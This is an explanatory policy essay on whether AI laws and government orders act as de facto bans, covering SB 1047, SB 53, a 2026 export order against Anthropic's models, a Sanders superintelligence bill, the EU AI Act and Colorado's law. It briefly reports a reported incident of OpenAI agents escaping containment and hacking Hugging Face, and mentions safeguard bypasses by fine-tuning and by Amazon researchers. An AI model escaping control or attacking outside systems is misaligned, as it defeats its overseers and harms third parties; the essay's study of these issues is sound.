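Opponents' best argument concerned the bill's treatment of modified models, and no amendment fully answered it. The bill barred developers from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Meta trains Llama to refuse to help with weapons or cyberattacks, but Understanding AI points out that users can easily remove those refusals by fine-tuning. Keeping the weights private might therefore have been the only sure way to comply.

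The machine learning researcher Andrew Ng made a similar point in *Blenders Versus Bombs*. He argued that an electric motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and that it makes more sense to regulate the bomb than the motor. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, published by a16z, Midha (2024) likewise told founders that the bill made developers liable for what others did with their models.

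The Assembly committee, which supported the bill and called its requirements "not onerous", shared some of this doubt. It cited a leaked and possibly unreliable account that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's own statement that its models' behaviour began to change after fine-tuning on roughly 200,000, about 65 million times fewer. Under the bill, the original developer stayed responsible until someone else had added nearly a third of the original computing power. The committee questioned whether a developer could guarantee a model's safety across that whole range, writing, "It is not clear that this is possible." Its remedy was to let regulators adjust the threshold from 2027.

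In reply, Wiener and his supporters pointed out that the August amendments limited the developer's responsibility to harm that its model had "materially enabled", which excluded harm a criminal could have done without the model. The bill also excluded information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Some supporters accepted that the bill might stop certain releases. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz told Understanding AI that if SB 1047 stopped a model, that was a sign that someone should have stopped it.

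Whether this last reply succeeds depends on the danger. If a modified model could help a small group cause mass casualties, the legislature wanted the model kept private. The reply is less convincing for cyberattacks, since a model that helps attackers also helps defenders find weaknesses. It was unclear whether a court would let Meta count the benefits in its favour.

A rough calculation suggests that this liability would have deterred Meta mostly through extreme cases, whose probability nobody could estimate well. The maximum fine for a first violation was $10 million for a model that cost $100 million in computing, but damages were uncapped. A 1 percent yearly chance of paying for a $500 million cyberattack would have cost Meta an average of $5 million a year, a small addition to the cost of training. The same chance of paying for a $50 billion catastrophe would have cost $500 million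 a year, which would have been hard to justify for a model that Meta gave away.

Open-source licences usually disclaim all liability, but the final text of SB 1047 would have voided any contract term that waived liability for a violation or shifted it to users. The text also had an apparent drafting error that favoured developers. It counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which, read literally, left out the cheap modifications that had caused the worry. A cautious lawyer would not have relied on this omission, because developers would still have had to plan for modifications of every kind.

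By August the predictions had become more modest. Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* had already dropped the claim that the bill would outlaw all open models, saying instead that it would make them "challenging, if not impossible" at the future frontier. Pirate Wires (2024), writing after the last major amendments, expected a "gradual death" of open models at the frontier. Mozilla (2024), in a letter with the open-source AI organisations EleutherAI and Hugging Face, supported the bill's goals but still wanted changes to protect open developers.

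These narrower fears were reasonable. The final text would have covered almost no open models, but it could well have persuaded Meta to keep its largest ones private. Since Meta was then the main American company giving away models of that size, its decision alone might have amounted to a de facto ban on the most expensive American open models. Users would still have had good substitutes. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published V3, an open model that SB 1047 would not have covered. V3 competed with the best closed models, and DeepSeek put the cost of its final training run at about $5.6 million.

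### The veto

Both houses passed the bill by wide margins, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered models based on their cost and computing power, when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions. He did not base the veto on the claim that the bill would ban open models.

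Open-source developers' fears may still have influenced Governor Gavin Newsom. Twelve days before the veto, he told a technology conference in San Francisco that he was worried about a chilling effect, "particularly in the open source community".

### Thresholds that existing models had already passed

Part of the distrust came from earlier proposals. In January 2024, a month before Wiener introduced SB 1047, the blogger 1a3orn disputed the common assurance that AI safety groups only wanted to restrict a few future systems. 1a3orn argued that these groups had repeatedly proposed rules that would have outlawed open models already in use (post reproduced in Ben's Bites, 2024).

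| Group | Proposed threshold | Open model above it |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | 10²³ operations, 80 billion parameters, or 70% on a standard knowledge test | Llama 2 |
| Center for AI Policy | 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 85% on the same test | Falcon 180B |
| The Future Society | 10²³ operations, or 68% on the same test | Llama 2 |

Only some of these proposals mentioned open release directly. The Center for AI Policy said in an interview that developers could not open-source models above its threshold. The Future Society wanted providers to be able to retract models they had already deployed, which is impossible once other people have the weights. 1a3orn inferred a ban from the combined burden of the Center for AI Safety's requirements, so the case that this proposal amounted to a ban is weaker.

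Defenders replied that the threshold was meant to trigger oversight rather than prohibition. Above it, a government could refuse a licence, and they had deliberately set it well below the level of real danger. The distinction is fair for a company that can apply for a licence and wait. It helps much less if the licence conditions include monitoring every copy, because the government would then have to refuse every open model.

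These documents were also proposals, not bills, and the groups' positions changed. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm sponsored SB 1047, whose threshold was a thousand times higher than the one in the Center's earlier proposal. Supporters could cite this as evidence of moderation, while opponents suspected the threshold would come down once a law existed. The $100 million minimum was a good answer to that suspicion because only the legislature could lower it.

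1a3orn's argument is therefore sound as history but has little bearing on SB 1047 itself. It also shows how quickly such thresholds go out of date. Llama 2 was powerful enough in 2023 that one safety advocate called for government action to stop its release, but it was ordinary by the following year.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener returned with a much lighter bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. According to Wiener's press release, the law makes the leading developers' voluntary safety commitments legally binding.

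SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report when they release a new model, and they must tell the state about serious safety incidents. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The law contains no shutdown duty and no rule that forbids a release because of what others might do with the model. Developers must explain how they protect "unreleased" weights, which implies that they may release others.

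New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a large model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the prohibition, brought the law close to SB 53 and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

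By early December 2026, no developer appears to have publicly withheld an open model because of either law. No major open model seems to have a licence that excludes Californians the way Tencent's excludes Europeans.

This is only weak evidence against the predictions about SB 1047, because both laws lack the clauses that opponents expected to stop open releases. SB 53 requires a company that publishes weights to write a report, but doesn't hold it responsible for copies that other people modify. Someone who accepted the de facto ban argument could still have predicted that Meta would tolerate this requirement. SB 53 has also applied for only eleven months, the RAISE Act doesn't apply yet, and some companies may expect federal preemption to remove both.

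The laws also affect few open developers. Most have revenue below $500 million or train with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and the Chinese companies that publish many of the best open models have less to fear from a state attorney general. That leaves a handful of large American firms, which may keep their weights private for other reasons. In July 2025, two months before Newsom signed SB 53, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". If Meta keeps its next model closed, outsiders would have trouble telling whether it did so to protect its revenue, prevent misuse or avoid liability.

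Training records might reveal an effect of the threshold that announcements don't. If large American companies began to publish open models trained with just under 10²⁶ operations while using far more for their closed models, the threshold would be a likely cause. If the open models used less compute than the closed ones but didn't cluster just below the threshold, that would suggest the companies simply prefer to sell their best work.

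## Orders and safety standards that developers cannot meet

On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's newest models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Spending more on compliance would not have kept the models online that evening, because Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign.

### A nationality rule that cut off citizens

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only three days earlier. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse, especially for cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations it trusted to use it to defend computer systems.

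The order came in a letter from the Commerce Department, which controls exports of sensitive technology. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 pm and covered access by any foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Formally, Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any of them access to Fable 5. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by the law firm Spencer Fane.

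Websites can usually guess which country a visitor is in from their IP address, which is how American newspapers blocked European readers in 2018. Nationality is much harder to detect, because a French engineer in Chicago looks like any other user there.

Checking passports at login would have covered only people who use Anthropic's models directly. Many people reach a model through other software, such as a coding tool or a sales platform, that sends their requests to Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that the restriction could extend to these indirect users. Anthropic would therefore have had to rely on thousands of business customers to sort their own staff and clients by nationality.

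Anthropic had one evening to comply, and it couldn't separate the users it was still allowed to serve from the rest. Because breaking export rules can carry criminal penalties, it shut out both groups. With a few months' notice, it could probably have built a service for verified Americans, much as banks check their customers' identities.

In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, called the order a de facto ban. That is accurate for American users, who lost a product the government still allowed them to have. For foreigners it was an outright ban, at least until Anthropic got a licence. The order was far from a de facto ban on the whole market, since only one supplier withdrew its models and users could switch to Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 or to a rival.

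### The dispute and the terms of return

The Commerce Department acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and that weaker models already on sale could produce the same results. The company argued that applying this standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers".

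Whether Anthropic was right depends on what the standard was, and the letter gave no details of the government's concern. No developer could meet a rule that banned every model with a known way around its safeguards. Anthropic suspects that no one can currently make a model perfectly resistant. But the government never announced such a rule. It left rival models on sale, including some that Anthropic said could do the same things, and it later allowed Fable 5 to return although the model still wasn't fully resistant. Anthropic's prediction is therefore convincing for a strict general rule, but it doesn't match what officials did.

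Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, gave the government's account at a congressional hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He would not confirm that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, and said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Another Commerce office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assesses such risks. Kessler also said that a letter of this type did not need review by the other departments that normally examine export licences.

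The officials had some reason for concern, because Anthropic had said the first Mythos model was too dangerous to release widely. A cybersecurity researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) said that if a company describes its product as a munition in every press release, a government will eventually believe it.

But the case for an emergency looks weak. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's own testers examined both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Some observers suspected revenge, since the company was already fighting the Pentagon over limits on the military use of its models. Allies of the administration denied this, and the public evidence doesn't show who is right.

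Access returned in stages. On 26 June, a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees from the rule on Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The exemption was practical because Anthropic knew who those partners were, whereas Fable 5 was open to anyone. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day. At first, only a set of American organisations regained access to Mythos 5.

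In return, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future models, and report malicious activity. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that Anthropic trained a new filter, which blocks the reported method more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often, so users got a slightly worse product than the one they had lost. Anthropic offered officials early access to important future models and computing power for testing them.

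The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises. Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and offers no hearing or appeal. The terms also did not make nationality easier to check. If the department issued the same order again, Anthropic would probably have to switch the models off for everyone, unless it has since built a way to verify its users' nationality.

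### A voluntary review and the launch of GPT-5.6

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI that promised a much gentler process. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out three steps:

- The National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model".
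- The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
- The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order calls this framework voluntary and says that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* notes that the order's 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, and that the order doesn't limit how long those partners may have the model to themselves. Many people understood the 30 days as a pause before public release, but a developer and the government could follow the order and never release the model to the public.

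OpenAI, the next company to launch a major model, released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June. It said that the government had requested the limited release and that it had shared the partners' names with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that the White House approved about 20 organisations, and that the list was unpublished and closed to applications. The release was limited to the United States, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

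Even a 12-day delay can reduce a developer's profits, because AI models go out of date quickly. Willison (2026) quotes Dean Ball, a policy expert who briefly worked in the Trump administration, as saying that developers have only a few months after release to make money from a model before competitors catch up. If a model earned its entire margin evenly over 26 weeks, a 12-day delay would cost about 7 percent of that margin, and a 30-day delay about 16 percent. A 90-day delay would cost about half, which may explain why the industry objected to the 90-day review in an earlier draft of the order. The loss would be smaller if officials tested the model while the developer was finishing its own checks, or if competitors had to wait just as long.

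### Does the disclaimer have any force?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. Conner reasons that OpenAI agreed to the government's request two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic. Officials then decided when the public could have the model. In his view, these steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one.

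The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion in June and added that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed". The administration apparently did not know either. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, described the approvals as "opaque, almost vibes-based".

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In September, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reported that the group Protect Democracy was suing for information about it. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) repeated the licensing argument for the legal site Lawfare. A company that wants to comply may therefore have to ask officials what the framework requires.

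By contrast, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argued that the disclaimer "slams the door" on an agency that would approve AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. Just Security explained that this could matter in court because a president can't create a permit system without a basis in law, and judges would quickly block one that had none. Both pieces appeared before the letter to Anthropic, so neither covers what the government did next.

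The disclaimer applies only to its own section of the executive order, and the Commerce Department relied on a separate export law from 2018. The government can therefore truthfully say that the order requires no licence and still use the export law against a company that releases a model without the voluntary review. Kessler came close to saying this at the hearing. When asked what would make the next developer come forward, he replied that companies now know the government has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's process.

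A court might reject the use of those tools. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. But users of Fable 5 see only its answers, not its weights or code, and the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside export rules. The department's letter also justified a rule for all foreigners by citing a regulation about military intelligence in a few countries, including Russia and China.

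The government could reply that access to Fable 5 gives away some of the technology, because rivals can train their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic itself has complained about foreign companies doing this. Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

In practice, the process now works much like licensing for the few models that worry the government, mainly because of Kessler's remark. Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that developers can apparently still release a model over official objections, but know that they may face legal and financial retaliation. A developer might eventually win in court, but could lose much of its model's most profitable period in the meantime. An ordinary licence would at least come with published criteria and a right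 of appeal. The best test of whether the review is voluntary would be a developer refusing it and launching a covered model anyway. If the government did nothing, the claim that the review is voluntary would be much more believable.

### Who has to prove what

Congress could replace these improvised controls with a proper licensing law, but it would have to decide who carries the burden of proof. Companies can sell most products until someone shows they are dangerous, while drug manufacturers must first show that a new drug is safe and effective. The dispute over AI is about whether to demand such evidence when nobody yet knows how to produce it.

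The computer scientist Stuart Russell is among those who think the government should demand proof of safety even if developers can't provide it. On this view, their inability to do so is no reason to lower the standard. We wouldn't let a company open a nuclear power station if it found the risk too hard to calculate. The argument is strongest for irreversible harm, since a regulator that waits for evidence of a catastrophe will act too late. Russell also supported a 2023 call to pause training of the most powerful models for at least six months, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

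A standard that nobody can meet today may also give companies a reason to invent a way to meet it. In 1970, the US Congress ordered carmakers to cut two major pollutants from new cars by 90 percent within about five years, although they had no proven technology to do it. Regulators granted an extension with weaker interim limits, and most 1975 models came with catalytic converters. The industry met the full standard by the early 1980s. Supporters of a strict AI standard can fairly cite this case, but the government postponed the full standard when enforcing it might have stopped car production. Carmakers could also measure exhaust fumes precisely, so everyone knew what meeting the standard required.

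With AI, the difficulty depends on what the developer has to prove. Some failures happen by chance, and ordinary statistics can put a limit on how often they occur. If a model passes *n* randomly chosen tests without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that

> true failure rate < 3 / *n*

To show that a model gives a dangerous answer less than once in 10 million requests, a developer would therefore need about 30 million tests without a failure. Computers can run and check many of these tests automatically.

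This calculation doesn't work for deliberate misuse, because attackers don't choose their requests at random. They keep looking until they find a method that works, and then anyone can copy it. Anthropic and outside testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch without finding a method that defeated them broadly, yet Amazon's researchers found a narrow one within days. More testing would have made such a discovery less likely, but no amount could prove that no weaknesses remained. Schneier on Security's *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (2026) goes further and says there is no technical way to verify the integrity of an AI system.

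A law that demanded proof of perfect safety would be a complete de facto ban because no developer could meet it, whereas high fixed costs usually leave one or two suppliers in the market. Even the most careful developer would fail along with the most reckless, so neither would gain anything from small improvements in safety. Supporters may still want this result if they think the danger is great enough, but they should then defend it as a ban.

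Schneier on Security also objects that banning one company's model gains little time. It assumes that other leading models are at most a few months behind and open-source models less than a year. This is a good argument against singling out Anthropic, but a weaker one against a rule for all developers. Even a few months can be valuable if hospitals and banks use them to repair their software before attackers get equally good tools, which is one reason to give trusted partners early access.

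Legislators can avoid an impossible standard by asking for evidence that a careful developer could produce. The authors of California's SB 1047 moved in this direction when they replaced "reasonable assurance" of safety with "reasonable care". Anthropic has proposed scoring each method of getting around a model's safeguards on four questions:

- How much does it add to what attackers can already do with existing tools?
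- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How easily can someone turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can someone find it?

If Anthropic is right that weaker models could match the results in the Amazon report, that method would score low on the first question and would not have justified withdrawing Fable 5. Anthropic has an obvious interest in lenient scoring, so someone else should do the scoring. But the company doesn't object to government control in principle. Even on the day it lost its models, it said the government should be able to block unsafe ones through a fair process set out in law.

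### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has written safety rules. The bill has not become law. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), their announcement mentioned a recent incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face.

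The ban on superintelligence is literal, so proof of safety would not lift it. A draft data-centre bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes other campaigners, including AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as calling for a prohibition only until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", along with strong public support. That is a burden of proof in Russell's sense, though it would be hard to tell when scientists had reached a consensus.

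The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill is formally temporary, but its length would depend on how quickly the government set up the regulator and wrote the rules, and developers could do nothing to shorten it. If Congress created the regulator but didn't fund it, the pause could last indefinitely, much as Europe stopped approving genetically modified crops for years while governments waited for a new law.

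People who support the ban because they fear future machines may be surprised by how much it would cover. Sanders and Casar's official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI whose abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across a broad range of domains". The definition also includes systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level, and systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

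Most researchers use "superintelligence" for something far beyond human ability, so the word "match" sets a low threshold. Today's leading models already do better than most people at programming, translation and many kinds of exam. The definition could well cover products that millions of people now use if "human" means an average adult, though those products might fall outside it for a while if "human" means the best expert in each field. The phrase "easily be modified" also makes the definition's scope uncertain, because a company can often make a model much more capable by connecting it to other software.

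Sanders and Casar could remove much of this doubt by specifying tests and a performance level above that of current models. But a fixed level might miss a dangerous system that did badly on those tests.

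## How de facto ban claims changed AI laws

Sanders and Casar openly want to stop companies from building a certain kind of AI. The sponsors of the EU's AI Act and Colorado's 2024 AI law had no such aim, but companies warned them that their laws would drive developers away. Legislators in both places later softened or postponed their rules. Missing technical standards, a lawsuit and pressure from Washington also gave them reasons to do so, which makes it hard to show that the warnings persuaded them.

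### The 2023 fight over general-purpose models

The European Commission's original 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament added one during the negotiations, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the Parliament's research service. Parliament's June 2023 draft would have required every developer of such a model, however small, to reduce foreseeable risks, involve independent experts and register the model in an EU database.

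Executives were already warning that companies might leave the EU. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI would try to comply but would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave. In June more than 150 executives, from companies including Airbus, Renault and Siemens, warned in an open letter that compliance costs and liability could drive innovative companies abroad. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become an adviser to Mistral, said the Act could kill the company. None of these warnings included figures, so nobody could check how much each duty would cost.

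In November, France and Germany refused to accept binding duties on these models, and a negotiating meeting broke down. In a joint paper with Italy, they proposed that developers follow codes of conduct and publish a description of each model, with no penalties at first. They argued that the risk lies in how people use a model, as critics of California's SB 1047 did the following year. France had a national developer to protect in Mistral, and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha.

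The December compromise created two tiers of duties. All providers had basic duties on documentation, copyright and training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" also had to test for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents and secure their models against theft. Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46.

Spain, which was chairing the Council, had proposed the split into tiers in October, before the talks broke down, so the three governments did not cause it. Their resistance more plausibly affected the details. The final Act lets providers use a code of practice to show compliance, and its threshold for systemic risk was well above anything Mistral had trained. But the duties were binding and carried fines, which the three governments had tried to avoid in their joint paper.

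Parliament's draft never became law, so we can't tell whether it would have put Mistral out of business. Days after negotiators agreed on a compromise, President Emmanuel Macron complained that Europe would "regulate things that we will no longer produce or invent". Mistral kept producing models, and in September 2025 investors valued it at €11.7 billion. The Act may have slowed the company's growth but didn't prevent it.

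### Stopping the clock

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, among them Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years. The pause they wanted would cover the duties on general-purpose models, due the next month, and the high-risk duties, due in August 2026. Many of the signatories were manufacturers and banks that mainly use AI rather than develop it. They complained about unclear, overlapping rules and worried about Europe's competitiveness, which is a weaker claim than saying a product would disappear.

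A Commission spokesman replied the next day that there would be no pause, and the general-purpose duties applied on schedule. In November, however, the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, which postponed the high-risk duties. The main reasons it gave were that the technical standards were late and that several countries hadn't yet set up the authorities to supervise companies. The Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, and a standard would specify how to measure it. Without one, a company could pay for an assessment in 2026 and have to repeat it when the standard came out.

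The Commission wanted the duties to start some months after it confirmed that standards or other support were ready, with a final deadline in case they were never ready. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, which are easier to plan for. Parliament approved the law in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and said the delay was meant to prevent "legal uncertainty", according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). The Council gave its final approval later that month, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported.

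The companies got about half of what they had asked for. The delay is 16 months for listed uses such as hiring and 12 months for AI in regulated products. Providers of new general-purpose models got no delay. The Commission granted a pause where the standards were missing but refused one where its code of practice was almost ready. So the missing standards probably mattered more than the letter, although the letter made it politically easier to admit the problem.

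Civil society groups opposed the change from the start. In November 2025, 127 organisations called the wider package, which also proposed changes to the GDPR, the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. One of their worries was a proposal to end public registration for systems that fall in a high-risk category but that their makers consider harmless, which would have left outsiders with no list of those systems to check. The Council restored the registration duty in its negotiating position.

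The delay also has a lasting effect, because systems already on sale when the high-risk duties begin are mostly exempt. Moving the date gives companies 16 more months to bring exempt hiring tools to market. A job applicant rejected by one of these tools in 2029 may have less protection as a result, even though the delay ended in 2027.

Critics of the Act weren't satisfied either. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they only postponed the duties. If the duties themselves cost too much, postponing them won't lower the cost. The Commission is still preparing a template for assessing a system's effect on fundamental rights and, Uuk reports, is taking comments on it until January 2027. If the standards are finished by late 2027 and companies ask for another delay anyway,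 missing standards were probably not their main problem.

### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's SB 205 covered AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. It required developers of these systems and businesses using them to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Businesses using them also had to run a risk-management programme, assess each system every year, tell people when AI was involved and let them appeal. The bill passed the House by 41 votes to 22 and the Senate by 28 to 7, according to TSS Colorado's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*.

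Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI bill in May 2024 but wrote that its "complex compliance regime" might hold back the industry. Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reported that the Consumer Technology Association had urged him to reject it. TechNet, another industry group, feared that Colorado would be alone in adopting such rules. This fear was reasonable because Connecticut had been considering a matching bill until its governor threatened a veto. The Colorado attorney general's office, by contrast, testified that the bill had too few safeguards.

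Attempts to amend the law failed in the spring of 2025, and Polis called a special session for August. A coalition of free-market groups and the trade association NetChoice asked for a "brief pause" (Caldara, Chilson and colleagues, 2025). The day before the session opened, a Colorado think tank published the numbers that opponents have quoted ever since (Common Sense Institute, 2025). Legislators moved the law's start date from February to June 2026.

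The institute fed several assumptions into a model of the state's economy:

| Assumed effect of the law | Jobs lost in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Growth in venture capital falls by 17% | 328 |
| Growth in venture capital falls by 39.6% | 764 |
| The whole technology sector's contribution to growth falls by about 40% | 30,359 |
| Production costs rise by 1% in six industries that use AI | About 40,000 |

The 17 and 39.6 percent figures come from an early version of the study by Jia, Jin and Wagman on European start-ups after the GDPR. Applying them to Colorado is questionable, since the fall in investment seems to have come mainly from American investors wary of an unfamiliar foreign law. The bigger problem is that in the third row, the institute applied the 39.6 percent, which measured how much less money European start-ups raised per deal, to the growth of Colorado's entire technology sector. That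 sector includes companies that need no venture capital and make no high-risk AI, and the estimate of lost jobs became 40 times larger as a result.

The last row also assumes a 1 percent cost increase, which the institute chose to illustrate what "even a minimal cost burden" could do. It didn't measure what an impact assessment costs a bank or a hospital. One percent of all a hospital's production costs is a lot of money to spend on impact assessments for a few software tools.

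Three months later, the US Chamber of Commerce applied the same approach to the whole country. Crenshaw and Richards (2025) wrote that the institute "projects" a 1 percent decline in productivity in Colorado, although the institute had assumed a 1 percent rise in costs as an illustration. From this, the Chamber calculated that similar laws nationwide could reduce employment by up to 713,000 jobs.

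Opponents also said that companies were already leaving. The Colorado Sun opinion piece *Colorado’s AI-regulation missteps offer lessons for state and federal lawmakers* (2026) cited a Colorado Chamber Foundation report as evidence that the law had helped start a "tech-exodus". The state chamber's widely quoted count is 98 companies that moved away or chose another site. But that count starts in 2019, according to Tucker-Smith (2026) in *Entrepreneurs Flocked to Colorado. Now Red Tape Is Driving Some Away*, so it includes five years before the law passed. Moving also would not have freed a company from its duties while it kept its Colorado customers, because the law applied to anyone doing business in the state. Some founders may still have left because they took the law as a sign of worse to come.

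Colorado's AI law never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026, arguing among other things that the law severely burdened AI development, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The Justice Department joined the case and, like xAI, claimed that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The state's attorney general agreed to hold off on enforcing the law, and on 27 April a magistrate judge suspended enforcement until the court ruled on xAI's request to block it (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*, 2026).

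Without waiting for a ruling, legislators introduced a replacement, SB 189, on 1 May and passed it by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it on 14 May. People still get a notice that AI is involved, and after an unfavourable decision they get an explanation within 30 days and can ask for corrections and a human review. The new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination, although older discrimination laws still apply. It also drops the risk-management programmes and annual assessments, which Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026), in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*, count among the old law's most burdensome requirements.

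There is good evidence that industry shaped this outcome. In *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says*, Woodruff (2026) reports that SB 189 was almost identical to a draft by a task force that Polis had set up on the Colorado Chamber of Commerce's recommendation. The Chamber's president sat on the task force, but so did a consumer advocate who supported the result. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, blamed the outcome on technology companies' spending and the Trump administration's opposition to state rules.

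It's much less clear that any cost estimate mattered. Polis had voiced his doubts 15 months before the Common Sense Institute published its cost estimate, and the lawsuit would have threatened the law regardless of what compliance cost. The estimates may have helped legislators justify a decision they had other reasons to make.

In late November, SB 189 was still due to apply from 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The US Chamber wants at least twelve more months. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complains that Colorado has published no quantitative analysis of what its detailed rules would cost businesses. The complaint is fair and applies equally to the Chamber's own figure of 713,000 jobs.

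### The campaign for federal preemption

Opponents of state AI laws also argue more generally that fifty different sets of rules could make a national product unprofitable even if each set is bearable alone. The R Street Institute's *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates* made this case as soon as Polis signed SB 205. Federal preemption, in which a US law overrides state laws on the same subject, would remove the problem.

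In May 2025 the House passed a large budget bill by 215 votes to 214, with a clause that would have blocked most state AI regulation for ten years. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had objected that Congress was offering nothing to replace state regulation. In July the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1.

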